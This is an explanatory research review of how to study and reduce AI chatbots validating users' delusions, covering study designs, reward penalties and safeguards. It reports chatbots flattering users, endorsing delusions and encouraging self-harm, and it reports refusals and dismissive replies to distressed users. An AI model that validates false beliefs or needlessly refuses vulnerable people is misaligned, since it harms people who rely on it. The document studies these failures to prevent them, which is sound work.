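Researchers have already made each kind of edit. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) rewrote one message from a person working with an AI coach and left everything else unchanged. The coach's next move shifted as predicted in four models from three companies. The study used this method partly because fully simulated participants had not behaved like the real ones. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) instead edited the chatbot's earlier replies and kept the user's messages.

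A factorial replay would combine the two edits in four versions of each conversation. The table uses invented numbers to show how often the next reply might validate a delusion.

| | Chatbot's earlier replies made neutral | Chatbot's earlier replies as in the log |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages made neutral | 5% | 10% |
| User's messages as in the log | 15% | 60% |

Compared with the fully neutral version, restoring only the chatbot's replies adds 5 percentage points, and restoring only the user's messages adds 10. If the two effects just added up, restoring both would give 20%. It gives 60%, so the other 40 points are an interaction that appears only when the user is steering and the chatbot has already gone along. With 200 independent replies in each condition, the margin of error on those 40 points would be about 10 points.

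Editing only one side of the conversation would be misleading here. If researchers neutralized only the user's messages, validation would fall from 60% to 10%, and they might attribute nearly all of it to the user. If they neutralized only the chatbot's replies, it would fall to 15%, and they might attribute it to the chatbot instead.

Researchers would have to edit the whole conversation history, because an earlier false claim can keep affecting a model after someone corrects it. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026), having the user retract a false claim restored normal answers in only 2 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. In five combinations where the effect lingered strongly, deleting the turns with medium and strong pressure reduced the gap from normal answers from 0.46 to 0.28. Only deleting every turn with pressure brought the gap to almost zero. A replay that left some of the user's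 steering in place would underestimate the effect of that steering.

The edited conversation also has to make sense. If an edit makes the chatbot express doubt that a door is waiting, a user who then thanks it for finding the door will sound confused, and the model may respond to that confusion. Researchers would need a control version that rewords messages without changing their claims, and they would also need to control for length. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* includes a check that replaces replies with neutral filler of similar length, but the filler is so repetitive that it could itself affect the model.

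Like DelusionEval, even a well-edited replay measures only the next reply.

### Following people over time

Researchers have to study the people who read the replies to find out whether validation harms them. The main difficulty is reverse causation. In an article from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2026), Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist who co-wrote the report on Ms. A, gives the example of a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers are a symptom of the mania, not its cause.

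Unlike Buck and Maheux's one-time survey, a cohort study could measure people's mental health before they use chatbots heavily and then follow them. Researchers could still mistake which came first, the heavy use or the psychosis, because psychosis often develops for months before anyone diagnoses it. They can reduce this problem by leaving out crises that begin soon after the first interview. They would also need to record what the chatbots wrote, since hours with a chatbot that questions delusions may have different effects from hours with one that endorses them.

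Another approach compares a person's own periods of heavy and light use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 patients each had one crisis in the past two years and spent 10% of that time using chatbots heavily. If use and crises were unrelated, about 10 of the crises would begin during heavy use. If 30 did, the crisis rate would be about 3.9 times as high during heavy use as during light use. Family history can't explain that difference, because it is the same in both periods. But an approaching episode could, if it led patients to use chatbots more, and Sarma's patient would show a similar pattern with showers.

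A staggered model release deals with this better, because a user's illness doesn't affect when the chatbot changes. Suppose one group of countries gets a less validating model in January and another gets it in July. If new cases fell from 27 to 24 per 100,000 in the first group and from 27 to 26 in the second between January and July, the estimated effect would be a fall of 2 per 100,000. This assumes that the two groups' rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The flattering GPT-4o update can't provide such a comparison, because OpenAI released it over two days and soon withdrew it.

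### Randomizing users to a less validating chatbot

A randomized trial avoids that assumption. Mehta and colleagues call an experiment that manipulates the chatbot's behavior the gold standard, but say it would be unethical. That is a strong objection to giving vulnerable people a chatbot designed to encourage delusions, since it would likely harm them without any benefit to them.

The opposite trial is easier to defend. A company would randomly assign some users to a version of its chatbot that validates less, which researchers have reason to think is safer. The rest would keep the current version, which they would have had anyway.

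Researchers can't be certain that a chatbot that questions users is safer than one that validates them, which is why they need a trial. Someone whose chatbot keeps questioning them might stop mentioning suicidal thoughts or switch to a more agreeable product. An independent group should therefore monitor the results and be able to stop the trial early. Users would have to consent, and both versions would have to provide crisis help. A company that already knows its current chatbot encourages suicide can't ethically keep it running for comparison.

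Milder trials are possible even in the other direction. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Over three weeks, the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas, including neglected sleep and unhealthy habits. Stanford's ethics board approved the research. The risks were much lower than in a crisis because conversations ended after at most 20 turns and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier ones.

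The three versions had the same instructions about tone, and a second step removed leftover praise from the neutral version's replies. A platform trial could use the same method to change validation without making the chatbot colder. Cheng and colleagues' experiments had no neutral group and compared agreement only with criticism. People who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), but they spent about as much time with others and their emotional well-being did not detectably differ. Agreement itself therefore seems to have a small effect on ordinary users over three weeks.

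A platform trial would need information on users' health from outside the chats. If a less validating chatbot made people stop mentioning their delusions, signs of psychosis in the chats would become rarer even if nobody got better. Researchers would also have to keep following users who left for another chatbot and count them in their original group. Otherwise the people who reacted worst could disappear from the results.

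### How many people a study would need

Psychosis is rare enough that most studies are far too small to detect a change in how often it begins. Ibrahim and colleagues' trial followed its participants for a combined 79 years or so, in which we would expect only about 0.02 new cases.

Suppose the usual rate is 27 new cases per 100,000 person-years, rounded from the earlier meta-analysis, and that a validating chatbot raises it by 50%, to 40.5. A standard approximation gives the size of each group:

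person-years per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two yearly rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. So each group needs:

7.84 × (0.00027 + 0.000405) ÷ 0.000135² ≈ 290,000 person-years

| Increase in risk | Person-years per group | Expected cases at the usual rate | Expected cases at the higher rate |
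|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.1 million | 1,647 | 1,812 |
| 50% | 290,000 | 78 | 117 |
| 100% | 87,000 | 23 | 47 |

To detect a 50% increase, researchers would have to follow 580,000 people for a year. Only a large chatbot company or a national health register could realistically follow that many members of the general public. OpenAI would need fewer than one in a thousand of ChatGPT's users. But someone would have to link the company's conversations to the register's diagnoses, because neither holds both.

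A real trial might need to be even larger, because participants could also use other chatbots. If this shrank the difference in risk from 50% to 25%, each group would need more than a million person-years.

Choosing the right participants can matter even more. Suppose validation triples the risk for the heaviest 1% of users and does nothing to the rest. The average risk then rises by only 2%, so a trial of all users would need about 147 million person-years per group, compared with about 29,000 for a trial of only the heaviest users.

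Among people with a yearly risk of 2%, detecting a 50% increase would take about 3,900 person-years per group. A network of hospitals could reach that number by studying relapses in people who have already had a psychotic episode. The result would be useful for those patients but would not show whether chatbots make healthy people ill.

### Studies under way and access to data

Current studies are much smaller or lack a suitable comparison group. According to UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, UCSF is inviting patients at its psychiatric clinics to share their chat logs, which Sarma's team will compare with what it knows about their mental health. UCSF announced the project with Stanford in January 2026. It should date symptoms and chatbot use more accurately than people's memories. But it mainly aims to find signs of illness in the logs, and it includes only patients who agreed to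 share them, so it can't measure how often similar conversations do no harm.

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They judged that chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 of them. Of those 28, 17 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients with psychosis whose chatbot use seemed harmless. People may be especially vulnerable early in the illness, or clinicians may ask more about recent habits when someone first falls ill.

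The researchers also judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and set off new ones in 3. They worked from clinicians' notes and did not have the conversations, so these judgments are weak evidence about cause. Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, but growing chatbot use could explain this as well as the new model could. Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow patients forward in time and include their chat logs.

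OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) announced up to $2 million in research grants, and the company later reported more than 1,000 applications. OpenAI says each project can receive between $5,000 and $100,000. It has notified the successful applicants, but its announcement does not name them. Spread over the 580,000 person-years in the example above, the entire fund would provide less than $3.50 per person-year.

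Matias and Epps (2025), in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, compare these OpenAI grants with the median of $642,918 for research projects funded by the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024. They argue that OpenAI is also withholding its records of how people use ChatGPT, which are more valuable than the funding. They also say that bereaved families often refuse to talk to scientists who take money from the companies the families blame, so company funding could exclude some of the most serious cases from a study.

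Independent researchers can share only part of what users give them. Moore and colleagues released DelusionEval's windows of up to 20 messages after eight people had checked them for identifying details. They kept the longer histories private because they could not reliably anonymize them. Other groups could use the released windows for a factorial replay, but they could not use them to study how weeks of earlier messages affect a reply. Mehta and colleagues plan to release yes-or-no labels for each message without the text.

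European law may give researchers access to some company records. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT counts as a very large online search engine. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks that include harm to users' mental well-being. Researchers vetted by regulators will be able to request data to study such risks.

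It is unclear whether ChatGPT's DSA designation covers ordinary chat, where the crisis cases occurred. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation concerns ChatGPT's search function. They see a case for covering chat as a "related system", but the Commission has not settled the question. Researchers without vetting can request only publicly accessible data, which excludes private conversations.

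Some useful data requests would not require anyone to read private conversations. If OpenAI released a model in different countries at different times, researchers could use the release dates, the number of users in each country, and national hospital records to compare how rates of psychosis changed.

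## Which safeguards fit which cause

Studies large enough to tell the four explanations apart could take years, and developers have to choose safeguards before then. A safeguard aimed at the wrong cause may achieve little or create a new problem, so it matters what each one would do if developers have misjudged the cause.

### Correcting what training rewards

If chatbots validate users because training rewards approval, developers could leave thumbs-up clicks and other short-term ratings out of the reward, or give them too little weight to override signals for accuracy. OpenAI withdrew its whole April 2025 update to GPT-4o at once, so its experience doesn't show whether this change would work on its own.

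Even without users' ratings, the reward could still reflect paid raters' mild preference for agreement. Shapira and colleagues therefore propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of every reply that agrees with a user's false belief.

The right size for λ follows from the formula for preference training. Let m₁ be the average of exp(β × reward) over the starting model's agreeing replies, and m₀ the average over its correcting replies. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁ ÷ m₀. The penalty multiplies m₁ by exp(−βλ), so:

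odds after training = odds before × (m₁ ÷ m₀) × exp(−βλ)

Agreement stays where it started if the penalty exactly cancels m₁ ÷ m₀, which gives:

λ = ln(m₁ ÷ m₀) ÷ β

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero.

In the earlier example, the model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, the bonus for agreement is one unit, and β is 2. Here m₁ ÷ m₀ is exp(2), so the penalty λ is 2 ÷ 2, or 1, the same size as the bonus. This penalty keeps agreement at 30%, when it would otherwise rise to 76%. With a penalty of half a unit, agreement would rise to 54%.

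Every agreeing reply receives the same penalty, so training still favors clearer or kinder replies, both among those that agree and among those that don't. Shapira and colleagues prove that no smaller change to the trained model would prevent the increase.

But this penalty can't bring agreement below 30%, because it cancels only what preference training adds and leaves whatever the model learned from supportive talk or fiction. A larger penalty of two units would cut agreement to about 5%, but it would also move the model further from what raters wanted, including in ways unrelated to flattery.

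Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty that holds *average* agreement steady. Suppose agreement receives a one-unit bonus on half of the prompts and none on the rest. A penalty of about 0.6 would keep the average at 30%, but agreement would rise to 49% where there was a bonus and fall to 11% where there wasn't. If delusional conversations were among those with a bonus, the chatbot would agree more often in them even though the average hadn't changed.

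The penalty also depends on software that detects when a reply agrees with a false belief. People often imply beliefs without stating them, and a neutral reply can be hard to distinguish from a mild endorsement. A model trained against a faulty detector may learn wordings that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy.

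### Changing what the model imitates

If imitation is the main cause, developers need to train the model on better text. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with the pretraining and fine-tuning data. They ranked training datasets by an internal signal linked to sycophancy, and in all three models the four highest-scoring datasets were fine-tuning datasets. Developers can use these scores to decide which datasets to check first, although a high score doesn't prove that a dataset makes a model sycophantic.

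Better examples are not enough if raters also reward agreement. Suppose better examples cut the starting model's agreement from 30% to 10%, while the bonus and β stay the same. The table shows agreement after preference training.

| Fine-tuning examples | No penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 76% | 30% |
| Better | 45% | 10% |

If a developer only improves the examples, preference training undoes the improvement, and the chatbot ends up agreeing with users more than it would with the penalty alone. A developer who is unsure of the cause therefore has good reason to both improve the examples and add the penalty.

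In its October 2025 update, OpenAI tried to teach ChatGPT to be warm and still disagree. More than 170 clinicians contributed, some by writing ideal replies. In one published example, a frightened user says that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT acknowledges the fear, then says, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It adds that feeling targeted doesn't make the user "crazy". ChatGPT had offered similar reassurance to the woman looking for her brother, but here it does so after rejecting the belief.

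| Subject | Fall in poor replies, live traffic | Fall in poor replies, judged by clinicians | Pass rate on automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with an earlier GPT-5. This makes the clinicians' smaller figures surprising. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said that GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further 65% cut in the same conversations would bring the total reduction to about 74%, but the clinicians' figure was 39%.

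The measurements covered different conversations, which may explain the gap. The automated tests also scored replies against OpenAI's own written rules, and a model can learn to satisfy those rules without improving as much by clinicians' standards. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Models can also disagree with a user and validate them in the same reply. A research assistant who graded replies for Kirgis and colleagues noted that GPT-5 had "redirected the user and reinforced its delusion in one sentence".

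Anthropic's results suggest that better examples on one subject can help with others. Anthropic says that sycophancy halved in Claude Opus 4.7's relationship advice and that the improvement extended to other kinds of personal guidance. But the same model endorsed delusions in 12.3% of the relevant DelusionEval replies, so less sycophancy in everyday advice doesn't guarantee safe replies to someone who is delusional.

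Developers can also keep the model close to its usual Assistant character by limiting how far its activations drift. When Lu and colleagues did this in a conversation with a simulated user who was growing attached to Llama, the model kept talking but gently suggested spending time with other people too. They don't claim its replies were the best way to help someone at risk. The limit should work whether fiction or the user's steering caused the drift, but it won't help if the usual Assistant is already too agreeable.

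### Interrupting a long conversation

If users' steering and the feedback between user and chatbot are the main causes, developers can restrict what carries over from one message or conversation to the next. They could stop storing a user's unusual beliefs, or reset conversations that become very long. But if someone mentions a suicide plan in the morning and the conversation is then reset, the chatbot may treat an ambiguous question that evening as harmless.

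OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a way to keep track of earlier signs of danger without keeping the rest of the chat history. A separate model writes short factual notes about those signs. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

OpenAI tested these notes, along with new training, on difficult simulated conversations. In long conversations, safe replies increased by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the signs of danger were spread over several conversations, safe replies increased by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, but a rate can rise by 50% only if it starts at two-thirds or lower. Before the update, then, ChatGPT must have failed at least a third of the long suicide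 and self-harm tests.

Seven months earlier, OpenAI had reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations. That test focused on requests for suicide or self-harm instructions, which are easier to recognize than a danger that emerges gradually, so a high score on it is evidently weak evidence of reliability in other kinds of long conversations.

The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes that could carry over into later chats. In everyday conversations, users had no meaningful preference between replies generated with the notes and those generated without them. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and violence, but not delusions.

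Another option is to restrict role-play. Moore and colleagues suggest limiting messages in which a chatbot expresses attachment or misrepresents itself as sentient. They acknowledge that such messages can be harmless in fiction, but one user in their logs began by generating stories and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of a character. A developer might restrict role-play only when other signs suggest a crisis, which would leave ordinary fiction alone. Moore and colleagues did not test either approach.

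### Comparing safeguards in simulated conversations

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) directly compared several of these safeguards using 30 fictional users based on details from 40 reported cases. An AI model played each user in 16-turn conversations in which the user became increasingly distressed and finally mentioned suicide, self-harm or harming others. Each user had two versions, one delusional and one only distressed.

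Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 endorsed delusions in fewer than 5% of their replies without added safeguards, so the researchers tested seven safeguards on four openly available models that did much worse. Most of the safeguards made the model write an assessment or plan before each reply. The table shows results for four of these safeguards in conversations *without* delusions. An odds ratio of 1 means no change from the model's usual replies.

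| Safeguard | Enabling or ignoring harm | Directing the user to help |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the user's distress | 0.36 | 1.88 |
| Assess distress, then plan the response | 0.50 | 1.71 |
| Assess delusions, then plan the response | 0.51 | 1.91 |
| Follow a fixed safety instruction | 0.62 (not significant) | 1.71 |

Assessing distress appears to be the best way to prevent harm when the user isn't delusional, with an odds ratio for enabling harm of 0.36. When the user is also delusional, the odds ratio rises to about 0.97 (0.36 × 2.69), so almost all of the benefit disappears. The only safeguard that significantly reduced how strongly the models endorsed delusions was assessing delusions and then planning the response.

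When asked to assess distress, the models detected at least a moderate level in 88% or more of the delusional users' final messages. But OLMo 3 directed delusional users to help in only 8.3% of its replies at this stage, compared with 37.2% for users who were distressed but not delusional. In delusional conversations, models that had gone longer without challenging the user's premises were less likely to suggest help. Comforting the user had a similar effect with or without delusions, so accepting the premises seems to be the danger more specific to delusional conversations.

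Asking the models to summarize the conversation before replying made them less likely to direct the user to help (39% lower odds). They also tended to endorse delusions more, perhaps because they had just restated them. OpenAI's notes differ because they record only signs of danger. A developer who summarizes long histories to save space should check that the summary doesn't present a delusion as fact.

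The simulated users responded to each reply, so conversations with different safeguards soon diverged. The results therefore combine a safeguard's effect on the chatbot with its effect on the simulated user. Real people may react differently, and none of the simulated users had delusions of persecution.

Shimgekar and colleagues reduced delusional language in simulated users by showing the chatbot a delusion score for each message. The approach needs no retraining and also worked in longer, 50-turn conversations. But a company that scores its users' delusions is collecting something close to health data. The researchers warn that others could misuse the scores, for example to target advertising at vulnerable people, and call for users' consent.

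### Finding people at risk and getting them help

If crises mostly occur because people already at risk use chatbots heavily, the priority is to find those people and connect them with human help. OpenAI has expanded access to crisis hotlines in ChatGPT and switches sensitive conversations to safer models. It has also added reminders to take a break, but has not reported a measured effect from them.

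False alarms are a problem here too. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the 1.2 million users who OpenAI estimates show suicidal signs each week, and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It would flag about 5.1 million people a week, and almost four in five would not be suicidal. That may be acceptable if the chatbot only adds a sentence about a helpline, but not if the company calls the police, because a more intrusive response requires more certainty.

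Asking the chatbot itself to detect delusions can be even less reliable. In Aquilina and colleagues' tests, a small Llama model wrongly flagged delusions in 62% of the messages from users who were only distressed, and OLMo 3 missed 80% of the delusional messages.

People outside the conversation may notice signs that a detector can't pick up, such as several nights without sleep. Anthropic says it has procedures for responding to safety concerns from users and third parties, including ways to judge how specific and imminent a suicide risk is. Support groups and ordinary mental health services can also help people who have stopped using the product.

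Effective age limits might have protected Adam Raine, who was 16, but not Allan Brooks, who was 47. Detection and referral could also miss people if the selection explanation is wrong, because they leave the chatbot's ordinary replies unchanged. The chatbot could still spend weeks telling someone with no history of illness that a delusion is true before any safeguard detects a problem.

### What caution can cost

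A chatbot can also fail users by refusing to talk. In Moore and colleagues' DelusionEval, which OpenAI and Google helped to fund, an automatic classifier found refusals in 5.4% of replies overall, and in 13.6% of replies in conversations chosen because the original chatbot had acknowledged someone's suicidal or self-harming feelings. Some refusals may have been gentle and included a crisis number, but others could have felt like rejection when the user most needed support.

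More cautious models can also sound colder. In Aquilina and colleagues' sample conversations with delusional users, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71 for dismissing the user's emotions and GPT-5.5 scored 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 2. Both models rarely endorsed delusions, so avoiding validation doesn't seem to require as much coldness as Claude Haiku 4.5 showed. But human raters agreed poorly about what counts as dismissive, so the size of the difference is uncertain. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a commentary on OpenAI's changes, accepts some coldness for the sake of safety and argues that clumsy safeguards are better than none.

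Replacing a model can itself cause distress. Yang and colleagues mention a backlash from users who had come to depend on GPT-4o. The backlash doesn't show how many people the change harmed, but a lonely user may experience such a change as losing a friend. Keeping an unsafe model available indefinitely would leave those users exposed to it, but developers could reduce the shock of replacing it by announcing the change early and helping people find other support.

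### What current laws assume

*How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) lists New York's law on AI companions as effective from November 5, 2025. The law requires operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services, and, during long conversations, remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, includes a similar crisis duty. It also requires a reminder every three hours to take a break, but only for users the operator knows are minors.

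The crisis duties fit the selection explanation, since they require the company to identify users who are already in danger and refer them to help. The reminders fit the feedback explanation, in which long, absorbing conversations are part of the problem. Neither law limits how far a chatbot may agree with a delusion or what its training may reward. The state attorneys general's demand for safeguards against sycophantic and delusional outputs comes closer to addressing those causes.

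A company could therefore follow these crisis rules while its chatbot kept validating users. A rule triggered by suicidal messages would also miss a man who feels wonderful because he thinks he has found a world-changing formula.

Reminders that a chatbot isn't human mostly tell people what they already know. In a persuasion experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of the participants who saw no label still knew they had talked to an AI. The participants were not in crisis, but many people in the crisis cases also knew they were talking to an AI. They believed the AI was conscious, and a reminder that it isn't human does not contradict that belief.

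In the same experiment, telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. Warning users that chatbots tend to agree with them might therefore help more than reminding them that chatbots are machines. A warning alone would probably not be enough, since even warned users sometimes spiralled in Chandra and colleagues' simulations.

### Measures worth taking under any explanation

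Developers can train chatbots to acknowledge a feeling without accepting a false belief, and to encourage contact with other people, even if they haven't settled the cause. This training makes the chatbot's replies less harmful if they contribute to crises. Even if the illness would have come anyway, such replies are close to what clinical guidance recommends for people with delusions.

Testing chatbots in long conversations before release is also useful whatever the cause. Mehta and colleagues recommend checking whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful reply, because some are inevitable across billions of messages a week. A test could insert such a reply into a conversation and measure how soon the chatbot corrects it. OpenAI now includes emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide in its standard tests for new models.

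Chatbots should also reassess the danger late in a conversation, using a record of earlier warning signs and checking separately for delusions. This helps both when the user's steering has made the chatbot less cautious and when the user's worsening illness has increased the danger. Letting relatives contact a person at the company would catch some cases that automatic checks miss.

Break reminders are worth keeping because they have few drawbacks and might help someone get some sleep, but they are no substitute for better replies. Automatically ending conversations, erasing all memory and making the chatbot colder are riskier, because each could harm people the chatbot was helping. Companies could try these measures on a small scale first, with an independent group checking what happens to users.
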